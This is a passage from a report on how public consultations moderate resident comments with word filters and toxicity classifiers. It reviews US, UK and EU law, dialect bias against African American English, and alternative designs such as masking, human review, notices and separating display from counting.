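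Courts infer the government's intention from its stated purpose, published rules and practice. They have generally treated social-media comment threads as designated forums if the government set no restrictions, and as limited forums if it announced restrictions in advance. A public discussion page about route 14 with published moderation rules would therefore probably be a limited forum.

### Word filters that courts rejected

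In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, moderated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. NIH prohibited off-topic comments and enforced the rule by automatically hiding any comment that contained words such as "animal", "testing" or "cruel". Nobody at NIH checked what the filters had hidden, and commenters typically got no notice.

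Many of NIH's own posts were about animal research. One showed a zebrafish's eye, and the filters would have hidden a reply saying that testing on zebrafish is cruel.

The court accepted that NIH could keep a discussion on topic but found the filters an unreasonable way to do so. NIH had never defined "off-topic", even for its moderators. The filters ignored the subject of the post and the rest of the comment, so one listed word was enough to hide a long, relevant comment. They also mainly affected critics of animal testing, though the court did not decide whether the word list was unlawful for that reason alone. The court contrasted NIH's system with the pornography filters that the Supreme Court had allowed in public libraries in 2003, where a reader could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

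The most recent appeal judgment on such filters is *Krasno v. Mnookin* (2025), reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Madeline Krasno, who had also sued NIH, brought the case over comments hidden by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where she had once looked after laboratory monkeys. The university's filters hid comments containing phrases such as "animal testing", though Krasno could get past them by writing "Anlmal testlng". Staff hid other comments by hand. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, found the university's off-topic rule both unreasonable and biased against Krasno's viewpoint. The university had admitted that one hidden comment, a reply to a post about a dog's cancer treatment, was on topic. Duke Law's record of the dispute, also titled *Krasno v. Mnookin*, lists nothing after this August 2025 ruling.

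The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas considered profanity filters in *Tanner v. Ziegenhorn* (2021). The Arkansas State Police had set the profanity filter on its Facebook page to "strong". The corporal who ran the page tried to find out which words the setting would block but could not. She also added her own list of words, including "pig", "copper" and "jerk". The filters hid four comments by Drew Tanner, a critic of the police, but he could still see them himself.

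The court ruled against both filters. The "strong" setting was too broad, partly because the police did not know what they were blocking. The court told them to consider turning the filter off, or using a weaker setting with a narrow list of obscenities. It could find no plausible reason for blocking "pig", "copper" and "jerk" other than hostility to criticism of the police. The jury had found that nobody deleted Tanner's comments because of his views, but the judge held that the choice of blocked words was discriminatory.

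The corporal's list also contained "ass" and two spellings of the n-word, one ending in -a. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers penalised these words in harmless AAE. The Arkansas court did not rule on them separately, and nobody appears to have raised the issue of dialect.

### Do these rulings extend to toxicity scores?

The bans on abusive language survived all three cases. Krasno and her fellow plaintiffs challenged only the off-topic rules, and the Arkansas court said that some filtering was acceptable on a page that children read. An American organiser can therefore ban abuse, but may still be open to a legal challenge over how its software applies the ban.

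A toxicity classifier has some of the faults that these courts criticised. An organiser who uses one can't list what it will block, just as the Arkansas police could not. The organiser also can't easily explain why the bus comment scored 0.62. The D.C. Circuit asked for "objective, workable standards". A court could find that a threshold of 0.6 is such a standard because it treats equal scores equally, but it could also find that the number only obscures the lack of a standard. The objection that a filter ignores context would be weaker than it was against a word list, because a classifier processes the whole comment.

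According to the D.C. Circuit, the test of reasonableness is more demanding where the government has opened a space to communicate with citizens. That is almost the only purpose of a consultation, so an organiser who filters comments carelessly would probably find it harder to pass the test.

Correcting mistakes quickly helps the public body. Before the filters caught Tanner's comments, the corporal had deleted one by hand because it said "this guy sucks" about an officer. Tanner complained, and about nine hours later the police let him post it again. The Arkansas court found that the deletion was not a violation, because such a brief removal would not deter an ordinary person from speaking. That is very different from holding a comment in a moderation queue until the consultation has closed.

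*Tanner* may be a less reliable guide to how strict the test is. The court treated the page as a designated public forum, even though the jury found that the police had published their terms before removing anything. Under the two later appeal rulings, the page would probably be a limited forum, and the police would have had to meet a lower standard. None of the three rulings is binding nationwide.

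Some organisers approve every comment before publishing it, as Polis's strict moderation setting requires. A government has wide freedom to choose its own messages, so these organisers might argue that the published selection is their speech, not the residents'. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument for the university because comments appeared without anyone approving them. It added that comments could more reasonably count as the university's speech if staff screened them all and published only those that suited its image. Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented, comparing the university's Facebook page to its alumni magazine, whose editor may choose which letters to print. He thought it made no difference whether a person or a computer applied the editor's rules.

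An organiser that screens for abuse is not choosing comments that flatter it. It has also told residents it wants their views, which makes the comparison with a magazine less convincing. But no court has ruled on a consultation platform that approves each comment in advance.

A successful lawsuit may not restore a removed comment. Krasno could seek an order to stop the state from continuing to use the filters, but the state's immunity from suit prevented the court from declaring past removals unlawful. The same immunity could limit a resident who sued a state agency after its consultation had closed. Cities and counties do not have this immunity.

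### Must the body consider a comment it has hidden?

The First Amendment gives people a right to speak but does not oblige the government to listen. The Arkansas court accepted that the police could ignore or delete the private messages Tanner sent them, although they could not ban him from the public page over those messages. If the same reasoning applies to a private web form, a resident whose response went unread would have to rely on some other law.

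When a federal agency proposes a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act's usual procedure, it must let people submit "written data, views, or arguments" and must consider "the relevant matter presented" before adopting the rule. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must also respond to significant comments. The Act's test is relevance, and it has no exception for swearing or slurs. A comment that insults an official but identifies a flaw in the proposal still contains relevant matter.

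The decision to publish a comment is separate from the duty to consider it. According to Regulations.gov, the website through which most federal agencies collect comments, agencies may redact or withhold submissions containing inappropriate language or private information. An agency can therefore black out a slur in the public copy while its staff read the original. If a filter deletes the comment before staff see it, the agency has used a rule about publication to avoid its duty to consider the comment.

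The Act would not help the resident in the bus example, because it binds only federal agencies. State and local law decides what a city transport authority must do with comments, and it varies widely. Even a challenge to a federal agency may fail under the rule of prejudicial error, which lets a court leave a decision in place if the mistake made no difference. One unread complaint that repeats 50 others would probably not be enough to overturn a decision. A challenger would have a much stronger case if the filter had removed every comment that raised a particular problem.

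English law starts from the consultation itself. The UK Supreme Court, in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), endorsed four requirements for a fair consultation, known as the Gunning principles after a case from 1985:

- The body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It allows adequate time for them to do so.
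- It conscientiously takes the product of the consultation into account when it makes its decision.

The passage in Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* traces these principles through several earlier judgments, including *Coughlan*, a Court of Appeal case about the closure of a home for disabled people. *Coughlan* established that a body that consults must do so properly, even if it had no legal duty to consult. An English council that chooses to ask residents about a bus route must therefore follow the principles, even if it didn't have to ask.

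A filter mainly risks breaching the fourth principle, because nobody can conscientiously consider a comment that software discarded before anyone read it. But the principle refers to the "product" of a consultation, and councillors normally rely on a summary by their staff, so it would be hard to argue that each of them must read every response. A more promising claim would be that the summary misled them because a filter had removed a whole line of argument. A council should face little legal risk if it counts a comment, passes its substance to the decision-makers and only keeps an offensive word off its website.

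As in the United States, proving a mistake may not be enough to overturn the decision. Courts in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different. Rerunning the analysis with the lost comments restored would give the organiser direct evidence on that point, which could help either side.

### Must the body check its software for bias?

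The closest authority is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a Court of Appeal case about facial recognition rather than text. South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had scanned, argued among other things that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

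Bridges won on this point. The Law Gazette reported that the court held the force had not done enough to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias. *PSED*, a barrister's note on the judgment (Goudie, 2020), draws on the court's reasoning to explain that the duty concerns process, not results. The force had to consider whether a policy that looked neutral might affect some groups worse than others. It lost because it had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, even though the Court of Appeal noted that there was no clear evidence of bias.

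Two excuses that failed in *Bridges* would be tempting for a consultation organiser:

- **The supplier won't say.** The manufacturer of the face-matching software had kept details of its training data secret. Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, slides by a lawyer at Liberty, the campaign group that backed the claim, draws the lesson that an authority can't meet the duty by pointing to a lack of information. Organisers who used Perspective were in a similar position, since Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training comments.
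- **A person checks every match.** Police officers looked at each alert before stopping anyone. The Court of Appeal called this an important safeguard but did not think it enough to discharge the duty, and remarked that people make mistakes too. A council that holds flagged comments for a moderator could expect the same answer.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm. It makes practical sense for the council to do the testing, because a resident who sees one missing comment can't measure a false positive rate, while the council can run 200 paired tests in an afternoon once it has the texts.

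Extending *Bridges* from facial recognition to comment filters is still an inference. *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a British government blog post from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, described the case as one of the few to apply equality law to algorithmic bias. Section 149 supports the extension because it covers everything a public authority does in exercising its functions. Researchers have also published evidence of bias in toxicity classifiers for years, so an authority could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. But "due regard" depends on the circumstances, and a court might accept a much lighter check for comment filters because scanning faces in a street is far more intrusive than holding back a comment. A British council would also have to test the varieties of English that its own residents write, because most of the evidence concerns AAE.

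### Does the EU's duty to give reasons apply?

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, appears to entitle residents to an explanation that most consultation platforms do not give. Article 17 requires a hosting service to tell a user why it restricted their content, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. The duty applies only if the service knows the user's electronic contact details.

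But Article 17 applies only to "information society services", which EU law defines as services normally provided for remuneration. A city that runs its own copy of Polis charges nobody and sells no advertising. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Humbel* (1988) that publicly funded schooling was not a service provided for remuneration, and a free public consultation looks similar. The city's platform is therefore probably outside the Act, although no court seems to have decided this.

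A commercial supplier is more likely to be covered, because the city pays it and under EU case law the payment does not have to come from the service's users. It remains unclear who imposes the restriction. Article 17 covers content that the provider restricts as illegal or as contrary to its own terms. If the supplier's moderators remove a comment under the supplier's rules, the supplier should have to give reasons, but if a city employee rejects it under the city's rules, the supplier can argue that it only stored the comment.

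For a provider that is covered, the wording of Article 17 fits the five outcomes unevenly.

| Outcome | Would the provider have to give reasons? |
|---|---|
| Blocked at entry | Unclear, because the site may never have stored the comment |
| Held for review | Unclear during the wait, but yes if a moderator then rejects it for breaking the rules |
| Hidden from other participants | Yes |
| Left out of the aggregation | Probably not, if the comment stays visible |
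| Downweighted | Yes, if the provider demotes it for breaking the rules, but probably not if the ranking only follows votes |

Article 17 is least likely to reach silent exclusion from the count, because the Act regulates what other people can see online.

### Could dialect bias alone support a claim?

In the United States, a claim based only on unequal error rates would face serious obstacles. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a racially unequal effect doesn't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection unless the discrimination was intentional. An organiser who left a classifier at its default threshold would normally not have intended to discriminate. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, but under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private individuals can't sue under it over unequal effects alone.

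The First Amendment does not clearly cover this case either, because AAE is a variety of language, not a viewpoint. A claimant could try to show that the filter mostly removed one opinion, as NIH's keyword filters did with opposition to animal testing. It might be easier to argue instead that the filter is unreasonable because nobody can explain it, review its decisions or get a comment restored. That argument succeeded against NIH without any statistics on who had written the hidden comments.

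British law is more open to claims based on a filter's effects. Under the Equality Act, a practice that puts people of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, even if nobody intended it, unless the body can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Dialect is not a protected characteristic, so the claimant would have to show that the filter's treatment of a dialect disadvantages an ethnic group. If the filter removes comments containing reclaimed slurs, the relevant characteristic could also be sexual orientation or gender reassignment. Keeping abuse out of a consultation is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether a less harmful filter was available. The claimant would also need evidence of the disadvantage, which the organiser may never have recorded.

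## What can an organiser do instead of dropping comments?

An organiser can hide an abusive comment from the public page and still count it in the result. The Scottish Government already does roughly this, although staff rather than software decide what to hide. Organisers could reduce the harm further, without giving up filtering, by masking single words, explaining decisions to commenters and hiring reviewers who know the dialect. Few of these designs have a track record in consultations.

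### Why organisers filter

Abuse can damage a discussion even for people who are not its targets. *AI Within Online Discussions* (Carstens and Friess, 2024) cites research showing that incivility lowers people's confidence that public deliberation can succeed. It also cites studies showing that frequent exposure to incivility on social media makes it seem normal and strengthens negative stereotypes of minorities.

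The groups whose comments are wrongly flagged also have reasons to want a filter. Black respondents in Chen and Lee's study wanted slightly more comments removed than White respondents did, and Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged most slurs harmful when outsiders used them. A Black or gay resident who finds slurs on a page about bus stops may leave without commenting. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in consultations.

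If an organiser switches off the filter, its staff also have to read the comments that the filter would have stopped. Bhatia and Sukthankar mention post-traumatic stress and depression among moderators who regularly see such material.

When a consultation draws a very large number of comments, organisers can use software that groups identical texts, so that staff can read each text once and record how many people sent it. The US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, which adds that rulemaking specialists usually consider a hundred or so a strong response. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Grouping works better than a toxicity filter in such cases because fake comments can be polite.

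In a 2019 staff handbook, the Scottish Government recommends a version of this for organised campaigns. Staff count responses that repeat a campaign's standard text but don't analyse each one. If someone edits the text or adds to it, staff treat the response as that person's own. If a resident added "and the 14 be late every morning" to a template, staff would therefore read that response separately.

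### Who benefits from a civility rule?

Suppose developers removed all the dialect bias from a classifier, so that it flagged the same insult equally often in every variety of English. Carstens and Friess argue that it could still favour people who are already at ease with formal debate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Theorists of deliberation disagree about what civility means, but software needs something it can detect, so developers mostly settle for vulgarity and name-calling.
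2. People learn restrained, impersonal argument through education and practice, and access to both is unequal.
3. A rule against vulgarity therefore costs some people nothing, while others have to change how they speak.
4. Groups with little power sometimes need disruptive language to get attention, so the rule may also weaken their most effective way of raising a problem.
5. Anyone who can foresee these effects and evaluates only the software's error rates is treating the people affected with "objectionable indifference".

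The second and fourth steps draw on the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders. Carstens and Friess also cite the linguist William Labov, who found that young Black people in some peer groups used ritual insults to bond and show verbal skill. They warn against assuming that all members of a group speak alike.

This argument is philosophical, and Carstens and Friess did not measure who loses out under any particular rule. One reply is that a discussion without rules also favours people willing to put up with abuse. Another is that the argument counts against banning vulgarity but not against banning attacks on people. Carstens and Friess largely accept that distinction, since they agree that hate speech deserves condemnation. They also cite the communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi, who treats incivility as behaviour that threatens democracy, such as attacks on social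 groups, rather than mere rudeness.

An organiser can prohibit only threats and attacks on people. This rule would allow "This timetable is bullshit", which criticises a proposal. There is also less reason to have any civility rule on a private form, where no other resident will read the comment.

The argument is strongest against rules about style. In its 2022 moderation rules for EngagementHQ, Granicus asks participants to avoid "text talk" and keep to "plain English". A resident who writes in African American English could reasonably take that as a request to write differently, even before any software scores their comment.

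### Separating display from counting

An organiser can give each comment two separate settings, one for whether other people see it and one for whether it contributes to the result. Most of the losses described in this report happen because a single decision controls both.

Take the invented comment "Two men at the stop called me a dyke and the driver shut the doors on me."

1. The form accepts the text, saves the original and gives it a number.
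2. The software scores it. A high score changes the display setting to "hidden until checked" and leaves the counting setting at "yes".
3. A reviewer decides whether to show the comment, mask the slur or keep the whole text hidden.
4. The analyst works from the saved originals, so the comment adds one to the themes of safety and driver conduct whatever the reviewer decided.
5. The report gives one total for all the comments analysed and another for those on public display.

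If the software wrongly flags a comment, the comment may become less visible, but it still counts towards the result. It is left out of the count only if a person finds that it is spam, a repeat submission or irrelevant.

The Scottish Government follows much of this procedure. It moderates all responses and does not publish offensive material, but says that it will analyse every response. In one set of 2,304 *Published responses*, it removed "small amounts of highly offensive material" from some, but according to a note above them, the analysis covers all responses. Elsewhere it left disturbing views in place and put a warning at the top of the page. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, also decides separately what to publish and what to consider, though for reasons of privacy. Its *Published responses* omit answers that contain confidential information,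 but the official making the decision and an advisory committee considered all the answers.

American rulemaking has a similar division. In a draft recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes the public docket, which exists to inform the public, from the rulemaking record, which includes all the comments an agency received.

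The Scottish rules are less consistent than the public notices suggest. Under the 2019 handbook, staff may remove an entire response from the consultation if most of it is strongly offensive, though they should warn respondents in advance. The handbook also defines redaction as removing a passage "but analysing and publishing the rest", which an analyst could take to mean that the removed passage does not count. In *Redaction training on Consultations*, a more recent reply to a freedom of information request, the Scottish Government states that analysts always consider the full unredacted response. Each team decides what to redact, so practice may vary.

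The Scottish Government's *Censorship of consultation responses* confirms that staff do all redaction by hand, so Scotland also provides no evidence about classifiers. Nobody seems to have tested whether analysts and ministers take a redacted response as seriously as an unredacted one.

### Where the separation breaks down

On Polis, a hidden statement gathers no votes, so an organiser can't hide a statement and still count it fully. If a useful statement contains an insult, the organiser could re-enter it without the insult as a seed statement, as the Computational Democracy Project recommends for statements with several ideas. The organiser could also read all the hidden statements and list their themes beside the opinion groups. The list would show that someone raised an issue, but not how many participants agreed.

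The best protection on such a platform is a narrow rule for hiding statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* advises organisers not to reject opinions they consider extreme unless those opinions are abusive or hateful. One reason it gives is that the vote tests the organiser's judgement, since half the population may turn out to agree with the opinion.

The same problem affects any forum that ranks ideas by votes or develops them through replies. A hidden idea still counts as one submission, but it misses the votes and replies it could have received.

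Analysts can also undo the separation by opening the wrong file. The Scottish Government collects responses through Citizen Space, a platform made by Delib. According to Delib's *Response publishing*, when an organiser turns on response publishing, the platform offers two additional spreadsheets, one of approved responses and one of published responses, both with the redactions applied. An analyst who used either would lose every passage that a moderator had removed. They could also lose entire responses from people who refused publication, because those responses never enter the moderation queue. An organiser can prevent this by naming the full export in the analysis plan and checking its row count against the number of submissions.

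Counting every comment also lets people inflate the total by organising mass submissions, such as the same insult about a councillor from 300 accounts. Grouping identical texts solves most of this problem. The Scottish Government gives another reason not to treat totals as votes. It warns that consultation responses can't show how much the public supports a proposal, because people choose whether to respond.

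### Which other designs have organisers tried?

| Design | Use in consultations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking a word or passage | Yes, in Scotland | Staff time for each response |
| Using scores only to order human review | No clear example, though platforms do send flagged posts to people | Reading every comment |
| Asking authors to reword | Yes, with word lists; score-based prompts come from social media and news sites | Little staff time |
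| Notice with reasons | Yes, on several commercial platforms | Templates and contact details |
| Appeal | Offered by email, with no published outcomes | A second reviewer |
| Reviewers from the affected community | No known example for moderation | Recruitment, pay and support |
| Jury learning | No, research only | Labels from many identified people |
| Publishing rejected comments | Yes, in Polis data exports | Checks for privacy and defamation |
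| Results with and without excluded comments | No known example | A second analysis |

### Masking the word and keeping the comment

In Delib's Citizen Space software, a moderator can redact part of a comment by highlighting it and clicking a button, then see the public version beside the original. Moderators approve or reject each answer separately, so they can reject an answer that contains an insult and still publish the person's other answers. They can record a reason for each redaction in an audit log. They only need to review free-text answers, because the software approves multiple-choice answers automatically.

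The rules for masking can be narrow. In the Scottish consultation on gender recognition, the team removed swear words, threats and calls for violence against a group, along with some material that raised legal or privacy problems. It left in strong opinions about the proposals, even ones that might offend people.

Masking preserves most of the content at a modest cost, but it changes how readers see the writer. In "Us dykes from the Thursday choir all get the last 14 home", a black bar over the second word would make a friendly remark look like an insult. A rule that masks "ass" everywhere would leave more bars in comments by AAE speakers than in other people's. An organiser can limit this by masking words only when they attack someone, but a person has to read each sentence to judge that.

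Readers may also suspect censorship. One person asked the Scottish Government for its redaction rules after finding blocks marked "Redacted text" in responses to a consultation on climate adaptation. Citizen Space does not show readers the reasons that moderators record. An organiser could replace the block with "one swear word removed" so that readers know how little is missing.

### Using scores only to order the queue

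An organiser can also use the software only to decide which comments moderators read first. Dixon and colleagues noted that if moderators start with the highest toxicity scores and publish as they go, a biased score may bring the affected writers' comments online sooner.

Using toxicity scores only to set the reading order fails if the moderators run out of time. If they start with the lowest scores and reach only 4,000 of 5,000 comments before the consultation closes, the 1,000 highest-scoring comments go unread, as they would with a filter. As in an audit, the moderators should not see the scores.

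Review speed matters even when every comment gets a decision. A comment posted on the opening day of a 42-day consultation loses about 5% of its possible time on the page if review takes two days. If review takes 40 days, it loses about 95% of that time and most of its chance to gather votes.

### Do rewording prompts push people out of their dialect?

A prompt appears after someone writes a comment and before the site publishes it. The writer can edit the comment, delete it or send it unchanged, so a prompt restricts speech less than a block does.

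*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation of a Twitter prompt that asked people to reconsider a tweet before sending it. People deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered the prompt, revised 22% and sent the remaining 69% or so unchanged. Tweets that triggered the prompt also received fewer offensive replies.

In the invented consultation described earlier, for example, the filter flagged 13% of acceptable comments in AAE and 4% of the others.

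| Per 1,000 acceptable comments | In AAE | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who see the prompt | 130 | 40 |
| Comments deleted | about 12 | about 4 |
| Comments reworded | about 29 | about 9 |

The prompt does much less damage than a filter that dropped every flagged comment, which would lose 130 AAE comments. But AAE speakers would still delete three times as many comments as other people, and the organiser would never receive them. Twitter's rates may not apply to a consultation, since many of its users had written something they knew to be offensive. A resident who has only described a late bus might ignore the prompt, or might be hurt by it and leave.

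Warner and colleagues examined these risks in design workshops with 18 people in late 2021 and early 2022. The participants were researchers, experts on online abuse, moderators and people who regretted sending toxic messages. Each group discussed a phone keyboard that would warn users about what they were typing. Participants worried that wrong warnings would be unfair, including to whole communities. Warner and colleagues describe a longer-term risk called algorithmic conformity, in which people gradually adjust their language to suit the software. This adjustment is the aim when someone is writing threats, but it harms people whose ordinary speech the software misreads.

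There is therefore good reason to expect the prompt to put some pressure on dialect, but no one has measured this. The workshops did not test a working prompt or compare dialects. An organiser could measure the effect by asking volunteers for permission to keep their first drafts, then having AAE speakers check whether the edits removed insults or dialect. If "The 14 be late every morning" becomes "The 14 is late every morning", the edit has removed the writer's own phrasing and the habitual meaning of "be".

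An organiser can reduce the pressure to edit by stating in the prompt that the comment will count either way, making the "send as it is" button as large as "edit", and asking about a possible personal attack instead of tone. Warner and colleagues advise against showing a percentage, because people who enjoy causing offence might compete for the highest score. They also suggest calling a message "inappropriate", not "toxic". The vaguer word may discourage abusers from taking pride in the warning, but it gives an innocent writer even less idea of what triggered it.

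### Notice, reasons and appeal

People who are notified that their comment has been removed have a chance to object. Granicus's 2022 rules provide for both an email to the author and a message on the page where the comment was, which lets other participants know that something is missing.

Organisers can tell participants when software has flagged their comments, though most don't. Under the Nevada Forum's *Digital Moderation Policy*, participants get an automatic message from the forum's platform, Go Vocal, saying that an "automated moderation system" flagged their post for review. Someone who knows that software made the first decision has a better reason to question it.

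For a comment that an organiser hides but still counts, a useful notice might read:

> We have kept comment 2046 off the public page because it threatens a driver (rule 3). Software flagged it and two people checked it. We will still count what you said about the bus stop. If you think we are wrong, you can reply by 12 June and someone else will look at it.

Notices take little work once the templates exist, but they need an email address or a page where authors can look up their comment by number. Appeals have a larger weakness because they depend on people who will argue with an official. If the filter wrongly hides 40 comments and one author in ten appeals, 36 mistakes remain. The people most comfortable writing an appeal may also be the people civility rules already favour. An organiser should therefore have a second person check every decision to hide a comment, and keep appeals for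 the mistakes that both reviewers make.

Granicus bans residents from posting complaints about moderation on the site and gives an email address for them instead. This keeps discussions on topic, but residents can't see whether others have had the same experience.

### Reviewers who know the dialect

Many councils hand moderation to their supplier. Derby City Council's *Forum Etiquette & Moderation* states that a global team from Granicus moderates the site 24 hours a day. Such a team can act quickly, but its members may never have heard how people in a particular neighbourhood talk.

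An organiser could instead pay local people who speak the dialect to review flagged comments alongside staff who know the rules. These local reviewers could recognise that "drove right past my ass" is a complaint about a driver. The supporting evidence comes from labelling experiments, such as those by Sap and colleagues and by Dorn and colleagues, and no published trial shows how many errors community reviewers would correct in a consultation.

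One reviewer can't represent everyone who speaks a dialect, and members of a community often disagree about reclaimed slurs. Reviewing also exposes people to abuse aimed at their own group, so an organiser should limit reviewers' hours and let them skip comments. On a small site, reviewers may recognise the writers, which is a reason to remove names first.

The same Scottish handbook describes a way to involve a community before moderation is needed. Officials expected few refugees and asylum seekers to write formal responses to a consultation on refugee integration, so they paid for groups to hold their own events. Organisers took notes, translated them where necessary and entered them in a standard questionnaire. More than 700 refugees and asylum seekers took part in 94 events. These events avoid the filter, but the results depend on how accurately the organisers record what people said.

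**Jury learning**, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in the 2022 paper *Jury Learning*, tries to reproduce a chosen panel in software. An ordinary classifier learns one combined answer for each text, while theirs learns how each labeller tends to judge. The organiser chooses the make-up of a jury, the software selects matching labellers from its data, and the model predicts how they would judge a new comment.

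Suppose the model predicts that five out of six AAE speakers would accept a comment, but only two out of six other people would. A jury of six AAE speakers and six others would accept it by seven votes to five. On a jury of two AAE speakers and ten others, only about five of the twelve would accept it, so the filter would hold it. The prediction for each person is the same in both cases, so the result depends on an explicit choice about who sits on the jury.

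When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries for judging online toxicity, the choices changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's make-up affects the decisions, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. Labelled data tend to record race rather than dialect, so a consultation would need new labels from people who speak the dialect. Because the jurors are simulated, an organiser who uses the method can't claim to have consulted dialect speakers.

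### Publishing what the organiser left out

An organiser will still exclude some comments, such as spam and threats with no other content. It can publish the number excluded under each rule, which takes almost no work if it has kept a log. The Scottish page refers to "small amounts" of redacted material, but without a figure readers cannot judge whether the amount was small. There may also be no central figures. In the Scottish Government's *Consultation comments reported as hate crime incidents* (2025), officials replied that they did not hold figures for how many comments teams had reported or considered reporting.

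Publishing the rejected comments lets readers check whether the organiser judged them correctly, which they can't do from counts alone. Polis organisers already do this when they release their data. Because publication can give a threat or a home address a wider audience, it is safer to put the rejected comments in a separate file, without names, after staff have removed personal details and anything defamatory. For the most serious material, the organiser could instead show the comments to an independent reviewer and publish only the reviewer's findings.

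An organiser can report the result with and without the excluded comments, so that readers can see whether the exclusions changed it. In the example about drivers who go past people after dark, the organiser could report that 30 comments raised the problem before staff restored the wrongly removed ones, and 60 did afterwards. The organiser should publish its rule for restoring comments before it sees either figure, or critics may suspect that it chose the version it preferred. If most of the excluded comments come from a spam flood, a third figure that counts each identical text once will be more informative.

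An organiser can also summarise a long discussion, which shortens it without discarding comments. *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration* (Tian, Zhang and Karger, 2020) introduces Wikum+, a tool in which users write summaries that sit above the comments they cover. Readers can open a summary to see the original comments, and the tool marks the summary as out of date when someone adds a comment beneath it. In one laboratory study, 35 people in small groups wrote one proposal with Wikum+ and another with Slack and Google Docs. In a second, 32 people formed two larger groups. Those using Wikum+ were more likely to say the process included their ideas, and independent raters judged their proposal more comprehensive and less biased.

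Only one larger group used each method, so the difference could be due to who was in each group. No council has published a trial of the tool with thousands of strangers. A summary can still replace a resident's vivid account with a bland phrase, but anyone can follow the link to the original and check.

### Taking civility out of the ranking

Downweighting needs a different remedy, because the comment is already on the page and in the count. Suppose a site gives each comment a rank based on its approval rate *a*, from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for its toxicity score *t*:

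$$R=a-0.2\,t$$

The AAE version of the earlier bus comment scored 0.62, and the standard English version scored 0.41. If 60% of viewers approve of each, the two would rank equally without the penalty. With it, the AAE version gets a rank of 0.476 and the standard English version 0.518. The AAE version would need about 64% approval to match the standard English version.

An organiser who removes the ranking penalty still needs to deal with abuse, but can do so by deciding whether to show or hide a comment. A person can review and explain that decision. A gradual penalty is harder to challenge because it never produces a decision to appeal. Without the penalty, popular insults may rise to the top if reviewers miss them, so participants need a way to report comments.

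Organisers who want to keep civility in the ranking, for instance to make the first page welcoming, should publish the formula and test its effect. A simple test is to rank all the comments with and without the civility penalty and see which ones leave the top 20. A better test is to show each visitor one of the two rankings at random and compare how many views and votes AAE comments receive in each, much as the Nextdoor researchers did with their filter. No consultation appears to have published either test.

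Comments may still be ranked unequally after an organiser removes toxicity scores. Polis shows a statement less often if early readers pass on it, whatever their reason. Showing new comments in random order until each has reached a minimum number of people, say 100, would keep the first few readers from determining how often others see it.

### A design for 5,000 comments

Suppose a council expects 5,000 comments on bus routes and safety at stops over six weeks. Residents submit them through a web form, and other people can read and vote on them. The council uses a classifier with a threshold that holds 4% of comments, or 200. It tested the classifier on paired texts before the consultation opened.

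| Stage | Software | People | Log | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Saves the text and numbers it | No decision | Original text and time | A receipt with the number and a copy |
| Screening | Publishes low-scoring comments and holds the others | No decision | Score, filter version and threshold | Whether the comment is online or waiting, and that it counts either way |
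| Review | Lists held comments by age, without scores | Two reviewers show, mask or hide each comment; a third settles disagreements | Decision, reason and reviewers | The reason for any masking or hiding, and how to appeal |
| Analysis | Suggests themes for every original text and groups identical ones | Analysts check the themes and read any text the software failed to process | Comments received and analysed | Nothing new |
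| Report | Calculates results with and without hidden comments | Staff explain any difference | Totals under each rule | A link to the report and those totals |

The council does not use scores to exclude comments from the count. Two people must agree before it excludes anything as spam, a repeat or irrelevant. When many identical texts arrive, they decide once for the whole group.

Suppose a consultation receives 5,000 comments, 100 of them abusive. The filter holds 80 of the abusive comments and 120 acceptable ones. If 500 of the 4,900 acceptable comments are in African American English (AAE), and the filter holds 40 of those, its false positive rate is 8% for comments in AAE and 1.8% for the rest. An organiser who dropped all 200 held comments would lose 120 acceptable ones, a third of them in AAE, although only about a tenth of all acceptable comments were in AAE.

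Here reviewers publish the 120 non-abusive comments, mask passages in 50 of the abusive ones and hide the other 30. The analysis includes all 200 comments. The filter is as biased as before, but its bias now delays comments, and the council limits the delay to one working day. Participants can report the 20 abusive comments that the filter missed.

The figures below estimate the review load at this flag rate, using assumed times that a council should replace with its own after a trial run.

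| Task | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing held comments | 200 × 2 reviewers × 2 minutes | 800 |
| Settling disagreements | 40 × 3 minutes | 120 |
| Sending reasons | 80 × 1 minute | 80 |
| Deciding appeals | 20 × 10 minutes | 200 |
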